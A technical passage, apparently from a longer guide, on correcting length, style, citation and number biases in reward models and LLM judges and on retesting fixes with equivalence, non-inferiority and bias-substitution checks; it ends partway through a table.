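A developer can also leave the scoring model alone and correct its scores afterwards. The crudest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) introduced a more flexible method, which estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it:

1. For each answer, take a set share of the answers closest to it in length.
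2. Fit a straight line that predicts score from length, giving each neighbor the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³. Here d is the neighbor's difference in length and D is the largest difference in the group.
3. Fit the line again with less weight on answers whose scores are far from it.
4. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one.

In this invented example, the adjustment reverses the ranking of two answers.

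| Answer | Length | Score | Typical score at that length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 300 words | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The method needs only scores and lengths, so it takes little compute and works on a closed model. But it treats every score difference that length predicts as bias. If 300-word answers usually score higher because they contain more useful information, the adjustment also removes the credit for that information.

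*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested both corrections on two reward models with RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. The fixed penalty was one point per 1,000 characters. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the better answer.

| Reward model | Correction | Better answer has the more elaborate style | Better answer has the plainer style | Overall |
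|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Typical score subtracted | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Typical score subtracted | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

A model that ignored style would do about equally well in both situations. Subtracting the typical score brought GRM close to equal performance, but it reversed the bias in FsfairX. FsfairX's overall accuracy was 71.3% before and after the subtraction, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the reversal. Some of the original 88.4% accuracy came from the preference for elaborate answers, though Shinoda and colleagues treat the drop from that figure as a loss of performance.

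Overcorrection can also carry over into a trained model. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on preferences from GRM with the fixed penalty, its answers became about 10% shorter. Without the penalty, the same training made them 16% longer.

### Correcting a preference for certain numbers

Some LLM judges give certain marks too often, whatever they are grading. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this by asking five judges to pick random numbers from the marking scale. Llama and Prometheus favored the highest number, Gemma favored both ends, and Qwen and Mistral often picked 1.

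Before a language model writes a mark, it gives each possible mark y a raw value l(y), which it converts into a probability. The correction changes the raw value to

l(y) + λ × log(U ÷ P(y))

U is the share each number would have if all were equally likely, P(y) is the share the judge gave number y when choosing at random, and λ sets the strength of the correction. On a scale from 0 to 4, U is 20%. If the judge picks 4 in 40% of its random choices, a correction with λ = 1 halves the weight of 4. If it picks 2 in 10% of them, the correction doubles the weight of 2. The judge's final score is the average of all the numbers on the scale, weighted by their corrected probabilities.

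The preferences changed with the task, so Asato and colleagues also tried putting the marking instructions before the request for a random number. With that version, the average rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.62 to 0.72 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 0.34 to 0.38 for judging the coherence of summaries. Most of the gain on the sentence task came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four judges gained 0.02 on average. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities and enough human marks to choose λ.

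### Removing a direction inside the model

Xu and colleagues could produce or cancel a judge's bias by moving its internal numbers in a particular direction. Fein and colleagues use the same idea to correct reward models. They record h, the list of numbers in the final layer after the model has read an answer, for many answers with and without a feature. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives the bias direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

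h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1, the fix removes all of it. To correct several biases at once, developers make the directions perpendicular to each other and subtract h's component along each one.

In many reward models, the last step is a weighted sum of these numbers, r = w · h. The fix then changes the score by −α(p · h)(w · p). The change is larger when an answer has more of the feature (p · h) and when the model relies more on that direction (w · p). The formula is the same whether that reliance is legitimate or biased, so if quality lies partly along p, the fix also removes some information about quality.

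Fein and colleagues built the direction for length from short and padded versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. They then tested how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, and the table gives these percentages. The wrong answers were about as long as the unpadded correct ones.

| Reward model | Right answer unpadded: before → after the fix | Right answer padded: before → after the fix |
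|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The four newer models penalize padding so heavily that they often choose a wrong answer instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. The projection reduced the penalty in all four, though the change in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa, by contrast, prefers long answers, and its 83.7% came from that preference. It was no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, and removing the preference didn't give it any ability to check mathematics.

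The fix also nearly eliminated the effect of hedging on accuracy. Adding a hedge to the right answer had lowered the newer models' accuracy by 23 to 31 points, and afterwards it changed accuracy by no more than 2 points. But the specification also requires a direct right answer to score at least as high as a hedged one. When the newer models could identify the right answer, they scored the direct version higher in 85 to 100% of cases before the fix and in only about 56 to 77% afterwards.

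Mitigation reduced position bias less consistently. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions of the right answer fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

Fein and colleagues could not use the fix to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. They conclude that the direction for agreeing with the user overlaps with useful information. They expect a simple projection to fail for model style too, because style is mixed up with content and its effect depends on the question.

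When the researchers removed several directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. But removing directions can change the scale of the scores even when the ranking stays the same. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. Any cut-off or training setting based on the old scores would need adjusting.

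The right strength also differs between models. Fein and colleagues measured whether reward models preferred confident wording more when the answer was correct. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 and then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it had already fallen from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1.

Shinoda and colleagues made a narrower edit. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most with five surface features, such as length and bold text, and fixed each neuron at its median value. This changed less than 2% of the neurons and caused little loss of accuracy, but it also removed little bias. On RM-Bench, GRM's accuracy when the better answer was plainer rose only from 45.7% to 47.6%, and FsfairX's fell slightly.

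### Retraining on matched pairs

Retraining lets developers change the data from which the model learned its bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had a lot of jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models exaggerated such patterns. Across five features in the matched pairs, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

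To correct this, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original preference labels, mixed in ordinary examples and trained the reward models further. On average, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. The gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

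The average combines mixed results. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so there was no excess preference to remove.

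The design of the new pairs makes this kind of overcorrection likely. GPT-4o added the feature only to rejected answers, so every new pair trained the model to associate the feature with the worse answer. A developer who wants the feature to have no effect on the score should also add it to the better answer in an equal number of pairs.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, trained a reward model on pairs that separate length from content more carefully. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length without changing its meaning. If the model prefers B to the shortened A, its original preference probably came from length, and the new pair goes into the training data with B as the winner. A second kind of pair compares A with a version of the same length but worse content, so the model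 also learns to respond to quality.

This took far more data than finding a bias direction. The researchers generated about 945,000 variants from 50,000 original pairs and kept 412,286 training examples. Full retraining raised the reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3% on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights, left it at 24.8%.

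The bias shrank, but 49.3% is about chance, and the model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%. As with DeBERTa, removing a length bias revealed that the model had little ability to judge quality. The retrained reward model was still better for training a chatbot. The chatbot trained with it gave answers about half as long as those of a chatbot trained with the original reward model, and won 32.6% of comparisons with a reference model, up from 28.5%.

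### Checking that the fix fits the cause

A fix can improve the measurement that revealed a problem without addressing its cause. Asato and colleagues' number correction relied on a wrong diagnosis in a fourth task, scoring how helpful an answer is from 0 to 4. Most judges gave 3 far too often, but a preference for that number does not seem to explain it, because the same judges rarely picked 3 when asked for a random number. The correction therefore made 3 even more likely, and the average correlation with human marks barely changed. Asato and colleagues blame the judges' limited ability to assess helpfulness, which adjusting the numbers cannot repair.

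A developer can misjudge even the direction of a bias. In the mathematics test, padding made the AllenAI model much less likely to choose the right answer. Yet across the answers in RewardBench 2, the model's scores rise with length, with a correlation of 0.37, and that correlation rose to 0.44 when Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty. Longer answers in the benchmark may be better on average. If so, a developer who took the correlation as a bias toward long answers and subtracted the effect of length would make the existing penalty worse.

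When a scoring model shows a bias, such as giving longer answers higher marks, the developer should write down the suspected cause and a result that would count against that explanation before choosing a fix.

| Suspected cause | Result that would count against it | Suitable fix |
|---|---|---|
| The marking guide asks for "detail" | The preference remains after someone removes the word | Reword the guide |
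| The raters who produced the training data chose longer answers regardless of content | In the training data, longer answers win no more often than shorter ones of equal quality | Retrain on balanced matched pairs |
| Longer answers contain more useful information | The judge also gives higher marks to padding | None |

The tester can check the fix on items that the developer didn't use to design it. If the fix for length used filler sentences, the new items could pad answers with repeated points or irrelevant background. The judge should ignore this padding too, and still mark an answer down when useful content is removed. The tester should also measure features that nobody meant to change. When Shinoda and colleagues used the fixed length penalty with GRM, Gemma 2's answers became shorter, but the average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

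Correcting a judge's results without removing its bias is sometimes enough. If a judge favors the first answer, showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels that advantage in a leaderboard. The judge is still biased, so the fix fails if someone shows each pair in only one order to save money. A developer who accepts such a fix should record the procedure as part of the scoring model and retest if anyone changes it.

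## Retesting the changed model against a pass mark set in advance

After making a fix, developers usually rerun the test that revealed the bias. A better result on that test is weak evidence that the fix worked, because they probably designed it with those test items in mind. The first test may also have overstated the bias.

### Why the original items flatter a fix

Suppose a tester measures 20 biases in a judge. Each bias shifts the pass rate by 5 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 3.5 points. Because of measurement error, the largest of the 20 results will average about 11.5 points. If a developer picks that bias, makes a useless change to the prompt and measures again on new items, the new result will average 5 points, so the change will seem to have removed more than half of the bias.

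Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyze the same error in a system that tries several changes and keeps the one that scores best. On average, the winning change looks better than it is by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the changes. The factor κ grows with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for 4 candidates to 1.77 for 16. In the example with 20 biases, there are no real differences, so h² is 0. With κ at about 1.87, the overstatement is 6.5 points.

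That formula assumes fresh items. Reusing items also inflates the selected version's score, because it was chosen partly for its luck on those items. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own task instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small, fixed set of items. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on 600 other items by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements.

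These were instructions for tasks such as school mathematics, so the exact figures don't carry over to AI judges. But a developer who keeps rewording a judge's prompt until the bias test results look good is following the same process by hand.

Hu and Tang's remedy is to score both the starting instruction and the final one on items not used in the selection. With 64 such items, the estimated gain was right on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. For a bias test, this means measuring the original model again on the fresh items, because the first test's result is a poor "before" figure if the bias was noticed because it was large.

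The original test items are still useful. If the changed model fails even on the items the developer used to design the fix, nobody needs to build new ones yet. Rerunning a fixed set can also reveal new faults as a model changes. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that runs one stored test set on every version of a text classifier and flags changes in behavior that exceed a preset threshold. In a pilot with three successive updates, it flagged 16 of 81 comparisons.

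### Fresh items, new wordings and a control

Fresh items need new questions, since a new padded version of an old question shares most of that question's peculiarities. Developers should have no access to these items until the fix is final. In its guidance on planned changes to medical AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to explain how they keep test data away from the people developing the model and, if they plan to reuse the data, what stops developers from learning too much about it.

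If a developer adjusts the fix after seeing a retest result, the same items can no longer serve as an independent test. A developer who expects to make several attempts should therefore prepare several batches of items and use a new one for each retest, keeping the rest unseen until then.

The retest also needs new wordings of the cue, because two versions of what seems to be one cue can have opposite effects. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* shows this for citations. GPT-5.5 judged plain answers against versions that included different parts of a citation, with 400 comparisons per variant. The table gives the percentage of each verdict.

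| Addition to the answer | Altered version wins | Plain version wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full citation block | 74.5 | 0.2 | 25.2 |
| Source titles only | 58.8 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| Citation layout with no evidence in it | 0.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| Evidence text with no source labels | 0.0 | 83.8 | 16.2 |
| Extra length with no citation | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |

A tester who used only source titles would conclude that the judge favors citations, while one who used only the empty layout would conclude the opposite. An average over all five variants would hide both effects, so the tester should report the result for each variant separately.

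Finally, the tester should measure a control: a feature that the fix was not meant to affect. Suppose a developer adds a warning about length to a judge's prompt, and the effect of padding falls by three quarters. If the effect of a prestigious author's name also falls by three quarters, the judge has probably become less responsive in general, for example by passing nearly everything. The warning would then deserve little credit. (If the control's effect grows instead, the bias may have moved to another feature.)

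### Choosing the pass mark

The developer should write down the pass mark before the retest, for the same reason that the specification comes before the first test. In its guidance, the FDA asks for "pre-defined acceptance criteria" for each planned change. If a change doesn't meet them, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't implement the change. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself.

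The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025. It is nonbinding, but a change that can't meet an authorized plan's criteria needs a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. In the European Union, Article 9 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, makes a similar requirement law for high-risk AI systems. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose but, like the FDA guidance, doesn't set a numerical threshold.

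The pass mark should depend on how the bias would affect decisions. Suppose a company uses a judge's pass rates to choose between two chatbots and treats any gap of less than 5 points as a tie. If one chatbot pads every answer and the other never does, a padding bias of 5 points would make two equally good chatbots look 5 points apart. A smaller bias couldn't make one of them win by itself, so requiring a bias below 5 points is defensible.

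Medical researchers similarly treat 9 mm on a 100 mm back pain scale as the smallest difference that matters, because patients begin to say they feel slightly better at that point, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*. Sometimes a regulator supplies the number, as with the 5% price gap in Colorado's draft rules for insurers.

*Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists (Lakens, 2017), suggests that researchers with no practical basis for setting a limit can use the smallest effect their sample is large enough to test reliably. In a bias test, this rule would reward developers for using small samples. With 200 answers and a flip rate of 17%, it gives a pass mark of about 8.5 points, and with fewer answers the pass mark would be even looser.

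### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test can't show that a bias is small. It assumes there is no bias, and a non-significant result means only that the data don't contradict that assumption. With few items, the data rarely contradict it. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

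An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the bias is at least as large as the pass mark. The model passes only if the data contradict this. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction of bias. If d is the measured net effect, SE its standard error and δ the pass mark, both of these must hold:

- (δ − d) ÷ SE > 1.645, which rules out a bias of δ or more in favor of the feature
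- (d + δ) ÷ SE > 1.645, which rules out a bias of δ or more against it

The second condition matters because a fix can overshoot, as the length correction did when it reversed FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers.

Both conditions hold exactly when the whole 90% interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, which cuts 5% off each end. The true bias can't be beyond both limits at once, so the chance of passing a model whose bias is at or beyond either limit is at most 5%.

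*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes this test for audits of insurers and lenders, with three possible verdicts. A model passes if the interval lies entirely within the limits and fails if it lies entirely outside them. If the interval crosses a limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass. This gives the firm a reason to collect more data, because a larger sample makes it easier for a fair model to pass. With a significance test, the firm would have a reason to collect less, because bias is harder to detect in a small sample.

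The burden of proof should depend on who makes the claim. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who formally certifies a violation, where a false accusation could be damaging. That auditor needs strong evidence that the disparity exceeds the limit, while a developer who says a fix worked needs strong evidence that the remaining bias is below it. If the data are inconclusive, neither has proved their case.

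### Finishing the example

In the invented example, padding raised a judge's pass rate by 12 points. The developer has now changed the prompt and set a pass mark of 5 points. The tester runs the changed judge on 200 new answers, each in a plain and a padded version. The table also shows the results for 1,200 answers if verdicts flipped at the same rates.

| | 200 answers | 1,200 answers |
|---|---|---|
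| Padding turns a fail into a pass | 20 | 120 |
| Padding turns a pass into a fail | 14 | 84 |
| Net effect | 3 points | 3 points |
| Standard error | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |
| McNemar's test for any bias | p ≈ 0.39 | p ≈ 0.01 |
| 90% interval | −1.8 to 7.8 points | 1.05 to 4.95 points |
| Verdict | Insufficient information | Pass |

With 200 answers, the fix does not pass, because the interval extends to nearly 8 points and the data are therefore compatible with a bias well above the limit. The bias is no longer statistically significant, but that is not enough for a developer to claim it has gone.

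With 1,200 answers, the interval fits just inside the limit, so the remaining bias is tolerable. McNemar's test is now significant, which shows that some bias does remain. A developer who required a non-significant result would therefore reject the fix, although they would have accepted it on the weaker evidence from the smaller sample.

The same combination occurs in real data. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark, compares how well language models solve puzzles in English and Korean. With a margin of 10 points, 12 models performed equivalently in both languages. McNemar's test, on 900 matched puzzles per model, still found a difference for four of the 12, the largest being 4.8 points. The paper calls those four results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". Practical equivalence depends on the margin, since a difference of 4.8 points would not have passed with a margin of 5.

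A tester can show this dependence by also reporting the smallest pass mark the data would have met, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own processing. In the invented example, this mark is 7.8 points with 200 answers and 4.95 with 1,200. Readers with stricter requirements can then judge the result against their own limits. The figure can't replace a pass mark set in advance, because any result would meet a limit chosen to fit it.

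Planning would have shown that 200 answers were too few. With 34 flips, the interval extends 4.8 points to each side, so the fix could have passed only if the flips had split exactly 17 to 17. The number of answers needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = flip rate × (1.645 + 0.84)² ÷ (pass mark − true bias)²

If the true bias is 3 points, this gives about 2,600 answers. With 1,200 answers, the fix would pass only about half the time. If the bias has gone completely, 0.84 becomes 1.28 because chance could push the result past either limit. About 580 answers are then enough. A developer who reduces a bias to just under the pass mark therefore needs a much larger test than one who removes it.

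Testing several fixes also raises the risk of a false pass. If the tester tries five fixes on separate batches of items, and each fix leaves a bias of exactly 5 points, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The developer should either choose one fix before opening the fresh items or correct for multiple tests with a method such as Holm's.

### Testing whether the judge still tells good from bad

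A judge that gives every answer a failing score, padded or not, would pass the equivalence test. The retest therefore also needs a second set of items with real differences in quality, and a second pass mark that limits how much accuracy the judge may lose.

This limit applies only to losses in accuracy, since a fix that makes the judge more accurate is welcome. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) describes the appropriate method, a non-inferiority test. If d is the changed model's accuracy minus the original's, and Δ is the largest acceptable loss, the test assumes that d ≤ −Δ, and the changed model passes only if the data contradict this assumption. Both models score the same items, and the calculation again has to group items that share a question.

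In the invented example, the developer will accept a loss of up to 3 percentage points of accuracy. The tester has both versions of the judge compare 400 pairs in which blinded readers agreed that one answer was better. The fix turns 40 right verdicts into wrong ones and 16 wrong verdicts into right ones. The net loss is 24 ÷ 400, or 6 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 10. The fix fails because the whole interval would have to be below 3 points to pass.

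The low end of the interval is slightly below 3, so the data don't quite prove that the loss exceeds the allowance, but they leave little doubt that there is a loss. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided McNemar's test for detecting a loss, and here it gives p ≈ 0.001. The best estimate is twice the allowance, so more pairs would probably confirm the failure.

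The fix fails despite its good result on 1,200 padded answers, because it has to pass both tests. Requiring both also makes a correction for multiple tests unnecessary, because a fix that exceeds either limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Overall accuracy would have shown the 6-point loss but not the 40 new mistakes behind it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flips" for items that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. These can occur even when average accuracy improves. As the title suggests, no single warning sign identifies them across all updates, so the tester has to compare the two versions item by item. Reading the 40 pairs may also show what the fix damaged. If the longer answer is better in most of them, the judge has probably started to penalize length.

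Because McNemar's test uses only the flips, Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out items that are unlikely to flip, and they cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the items that flipped. This saves money, but each lost verdict then counts for more percentage points. If the tester had left out 200 pairs that never flip, the same 24 lost verdicts would be a loss of 12 points instead of 6. A tester who filters items this way has to adjust the pass mark too.

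The resolution test was also rather small. With a flip rate of 14%, a fix that does no harm would pass only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 960 pairs. A developer who skips this calculation may reject a good fix.

### How strict prompts cost judges their resolution

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* shows how large a loss of resolution can be. Its test set, TraceJudgeBench, asks whether judges favor answers that display citations, and whether warnings against this do any damage. It has three kinds of pair:

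- In equivalent pairs, both answers have the same content and one also displays citations. The right verdict is a tie.
- In correctness conflicts, one answer is right and the other wrong, and either may have the citations.
- In graded pairs, both answers reach the same correct conclusion, but the one without citations explains it better. In the "moderate" pairs, the cited answer omits or weakens a necessary step in the support. In the "soft" pairs, it is merely a little more generic.

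A report that gives only the total number of ties mixes successes with failures, because the meaning of a tie depends on the type of pair. For an equivalent pair, a tie is correct. For a soft pair, it is a reasonable response to a close call, since at least one of two human readers called a tie in 96 of the 100 pairs. For a moderate pair, it usually means the judge missed a real difference, because the readers nearly always preferred the plain answer.

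The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer in the moderate pairs under each of the five prompts, as a percentage of 200 comparisons (100 pairs in both orders). Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: choose the better answer | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
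| Mild warning: don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Ignore format: disregard citations, length and polish unless they add substance | 99 | 91 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 97 |
| Correctness first: use the quality of the support only to break ties | 99 | 71.5 | 79 | 90 | 43 |
| Strict: call a tie if both conclusions are correct | 2 | 11 | 15 | 25.5 | 52 |

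The warnings eliminated the bias by the usual measure. GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of the soft comparisons with the plain prompt, and in none with any of the warnings. The paper calls these cited answers "worse", but its human readers mostly saw no clear difference. GPT-5.5 also judged equivalent pairs made by adding citations to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. It chose the cited version 85.8% of the time with the plain prompt and called every pair a tie with strict instructions.

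On the moderate pairs, the strict prompt lowered resolution by 89 points for Claude and 98 points for GPT-5.5. These drops, the most dramatic in the paper, mainly show that the judges followed instructions. The prompt requires them to call a tie even when the answers differ in the detail of their support, which is how the moderate pairs differ. The researchers call the prompt a "stress-test endpoint" and don't recommend using it.

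The correctness-first prompt is better evidence because it explicitly lets the judge use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker. With that prompt, Claude still lost 28.5 points, DeepSeek 20.5 and Gemma 57, while GPT-5.5 lost only one. Claude's ties also had little relation to human doubt. Claude called a tie at least once on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs, but people had called ties on only about 12% of those 42, only slightly more than the 9% for moderate pairs in general.

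The wording of a prompt can matter less than the rule it contains. On 50 similar pairs about company finances, rewording the prompts to ignore format and to put correctness first changed Claude's results by no more than 3 points. Adding a rule that equal conclusions must always count as a tie produced a tie in every comparison.

A resolution test made only of easy pairs would have missed most of this, because the commercial judges mostly stayed accurate on the correctness conflicts under the stricter prompts. A resolution test should therefore include pairs with differences as small as those the judge must detect in use.

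The loss is avoidable. When the TRACE method removed citation displays before the comparison, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5 to 100% of the moderate comparisons and never chose the worse one.

TRACE also removed an unfair advantage for citations when the researchers ranked four ways of producing answers. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 scored the version with full support and citations 98, and the version with full support but no citations 67. With TRACE, both scored 83.

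These results may overstate how well the judge itself does with TRACE, because a model first converts both answers into a standard record with a field for missing support, and filling in that field is part of the judging. TRACE costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single verdict, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5.

The mild warning may be enough. With it, the three commercial judges never chose the cited answer in a soft pair, and they kept 96.5 to 100% of their verdicts for the better answer in the moderate pairs. The stricter prompts could not lower the soft-pair figure any further, and each reduced resolution more for Claude and DeepSeek. If the allowed loss of resolution were 3 points, the ignore-format prompt would already be too strict for both, since they lost 9 and 17 points. Developers should therefore start with the mildest prompt that meets the pass mark for bias.

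## Checking whether the bias has moved to another feature

A changed scoring model can pass the retests for bias and accuracy and still cause trouble when developers train a chatbot on its scores. Training produces new answers, and once padding no longer raises the score, another irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, may take its place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names this failure and argues that the usual tests can't detect it.

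The problem arises whenever someone optimizes against a score, such as by training on it, using best-of-N sampling, or repeatedly rewriting a chatbot's instructions to raise an AI judge's marks. If a judge only grades a finished batch of answers, a retest on similar answers is enough.

### Why optimized answers differ from test answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 64 answers to a question and returns the one with the highest reward model score. Answers chosen this way have more of the features that raise the score, including combinations of features that are rare in a test set. If only 3 of 1,000 test answers are both very short and very confident, large scoring errors on those three barely affect the measured accuracy, but optimizing for the score can make such answers common.

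Training has a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting chatbot, and β sets its strength. In theory, the best possible result of this training gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score ÷ β)

With β = 1, an answer that scores two points higher than its rival becomes about seven times more likely, relative to that rival, than it was before. The result therefore depends on what the starting chatbot tends to write and on the size of the score differences, and a test of ranking accuracy measures neither.

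A fix can pass its test automatically. Suppose a developer uses a test set to estimate how much the score depends on length, then subtracts that amount from the score. If the developer measures again on the same test set, the score will show no dependence on length, because the correction was chosen to produce that result.

### A worked example with two features

In this invented example, a reward model scores answers on their length, with a weight of 0.5, and on how confident they sound, with a weight of 0.3. Both features have a variance of 1. Their correlation in the starting chatbot's answers is −0.5, because longer answers tend to contain more hedges.

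Lamparth and colleagues show that when a score is a weighted sum of normally distributed features, training shifts the features' averages by their covariance matrix times the weights, divided by β. With β = 1 and two features of unit variance, each feature's average shifts by its own weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight.

| | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the fix | 0.5 | 0.3 |
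| Shift before the fix | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Weight after the fix | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shift after the fix | 0 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.30 |

Before the fix, the preference for length encouraged hedging, which mostly cancelled the effect of the preference for confidence. Removing the length weight lets confidence rise six times as far. A tester who measured only the reward model's preference for confidence would find a weight of 0.3 before and after the fix and wrongly conclude that the fix had no side effects.

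The change in confidence, 0.25, is the removed weight times the correlation, with the sign reversed. This suggests that a tester should look at the features that correlate with the corrected feature in the starting chatbot's own answers, since these are the most likely to move.

### Possible outcomes of a fix

Lamparth and colleagues compare two chatbots, one trained on the original score and one on the corrected score. They classify the fix by what happens to true quality and to the other irrelevant features.

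| Change in true quality | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

A fix that improves quality but introduces a new bias is easy to mistake for a complete success, because the gain outweighs the harm. The developer may then keep the fix and find the new bias much later.

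The definition of "no effect" includes a fix that shortens answers without changing quality or any other feature, which is what many developers want from a length correction. A shift in another feature counts in either direction, so a length fix that also reduced unnecessary headings would be a "contaminated success" at best. A tester should therefore record what happened to the corrected feature and whether each other feature moved in a harmful direction.

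Overcorrection may occur because the fix is too strong or because the feature carries real information about quality. To tell which, the developer can apply the fix at partial strength, such as 25%, 50% and 75%. If some partial strength gives better answers than no fix, the full fix was too strong. If none does, the fix is probably removing useful information, and adjusting its strength won't help.

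A last possibility is that the outcome depends on the test set used to build the fix. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a score with a curved dependence on one feature. A test set of typical answers put the feature's weight at 1.0, and one whose answers had unusually low values of the feature put it at −1.4. The same method therefore reduced the reward for the feature in one case and increased it in the other. The first version led to harmful substitution and the second to contaminated success. (Test data and real use can also disagree about the direction of a bias, as with Amsterdam's welfare-fraud score in the next section.)

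### What a fixed test set can and can't establish

The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that scores calculated on a fixed test set can't always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates and style-adjusted accuracy. It holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer, and adding more items or features to the test set doesn't help.

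The proof uses four starting chatbots. The table adapts the proof to the example above, where the fix removes a length weight of 0.5. The example now includes quality as a third feature, which is uncorrelated with confidence.

| Starting chatbot | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
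| A | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.20 | Success |
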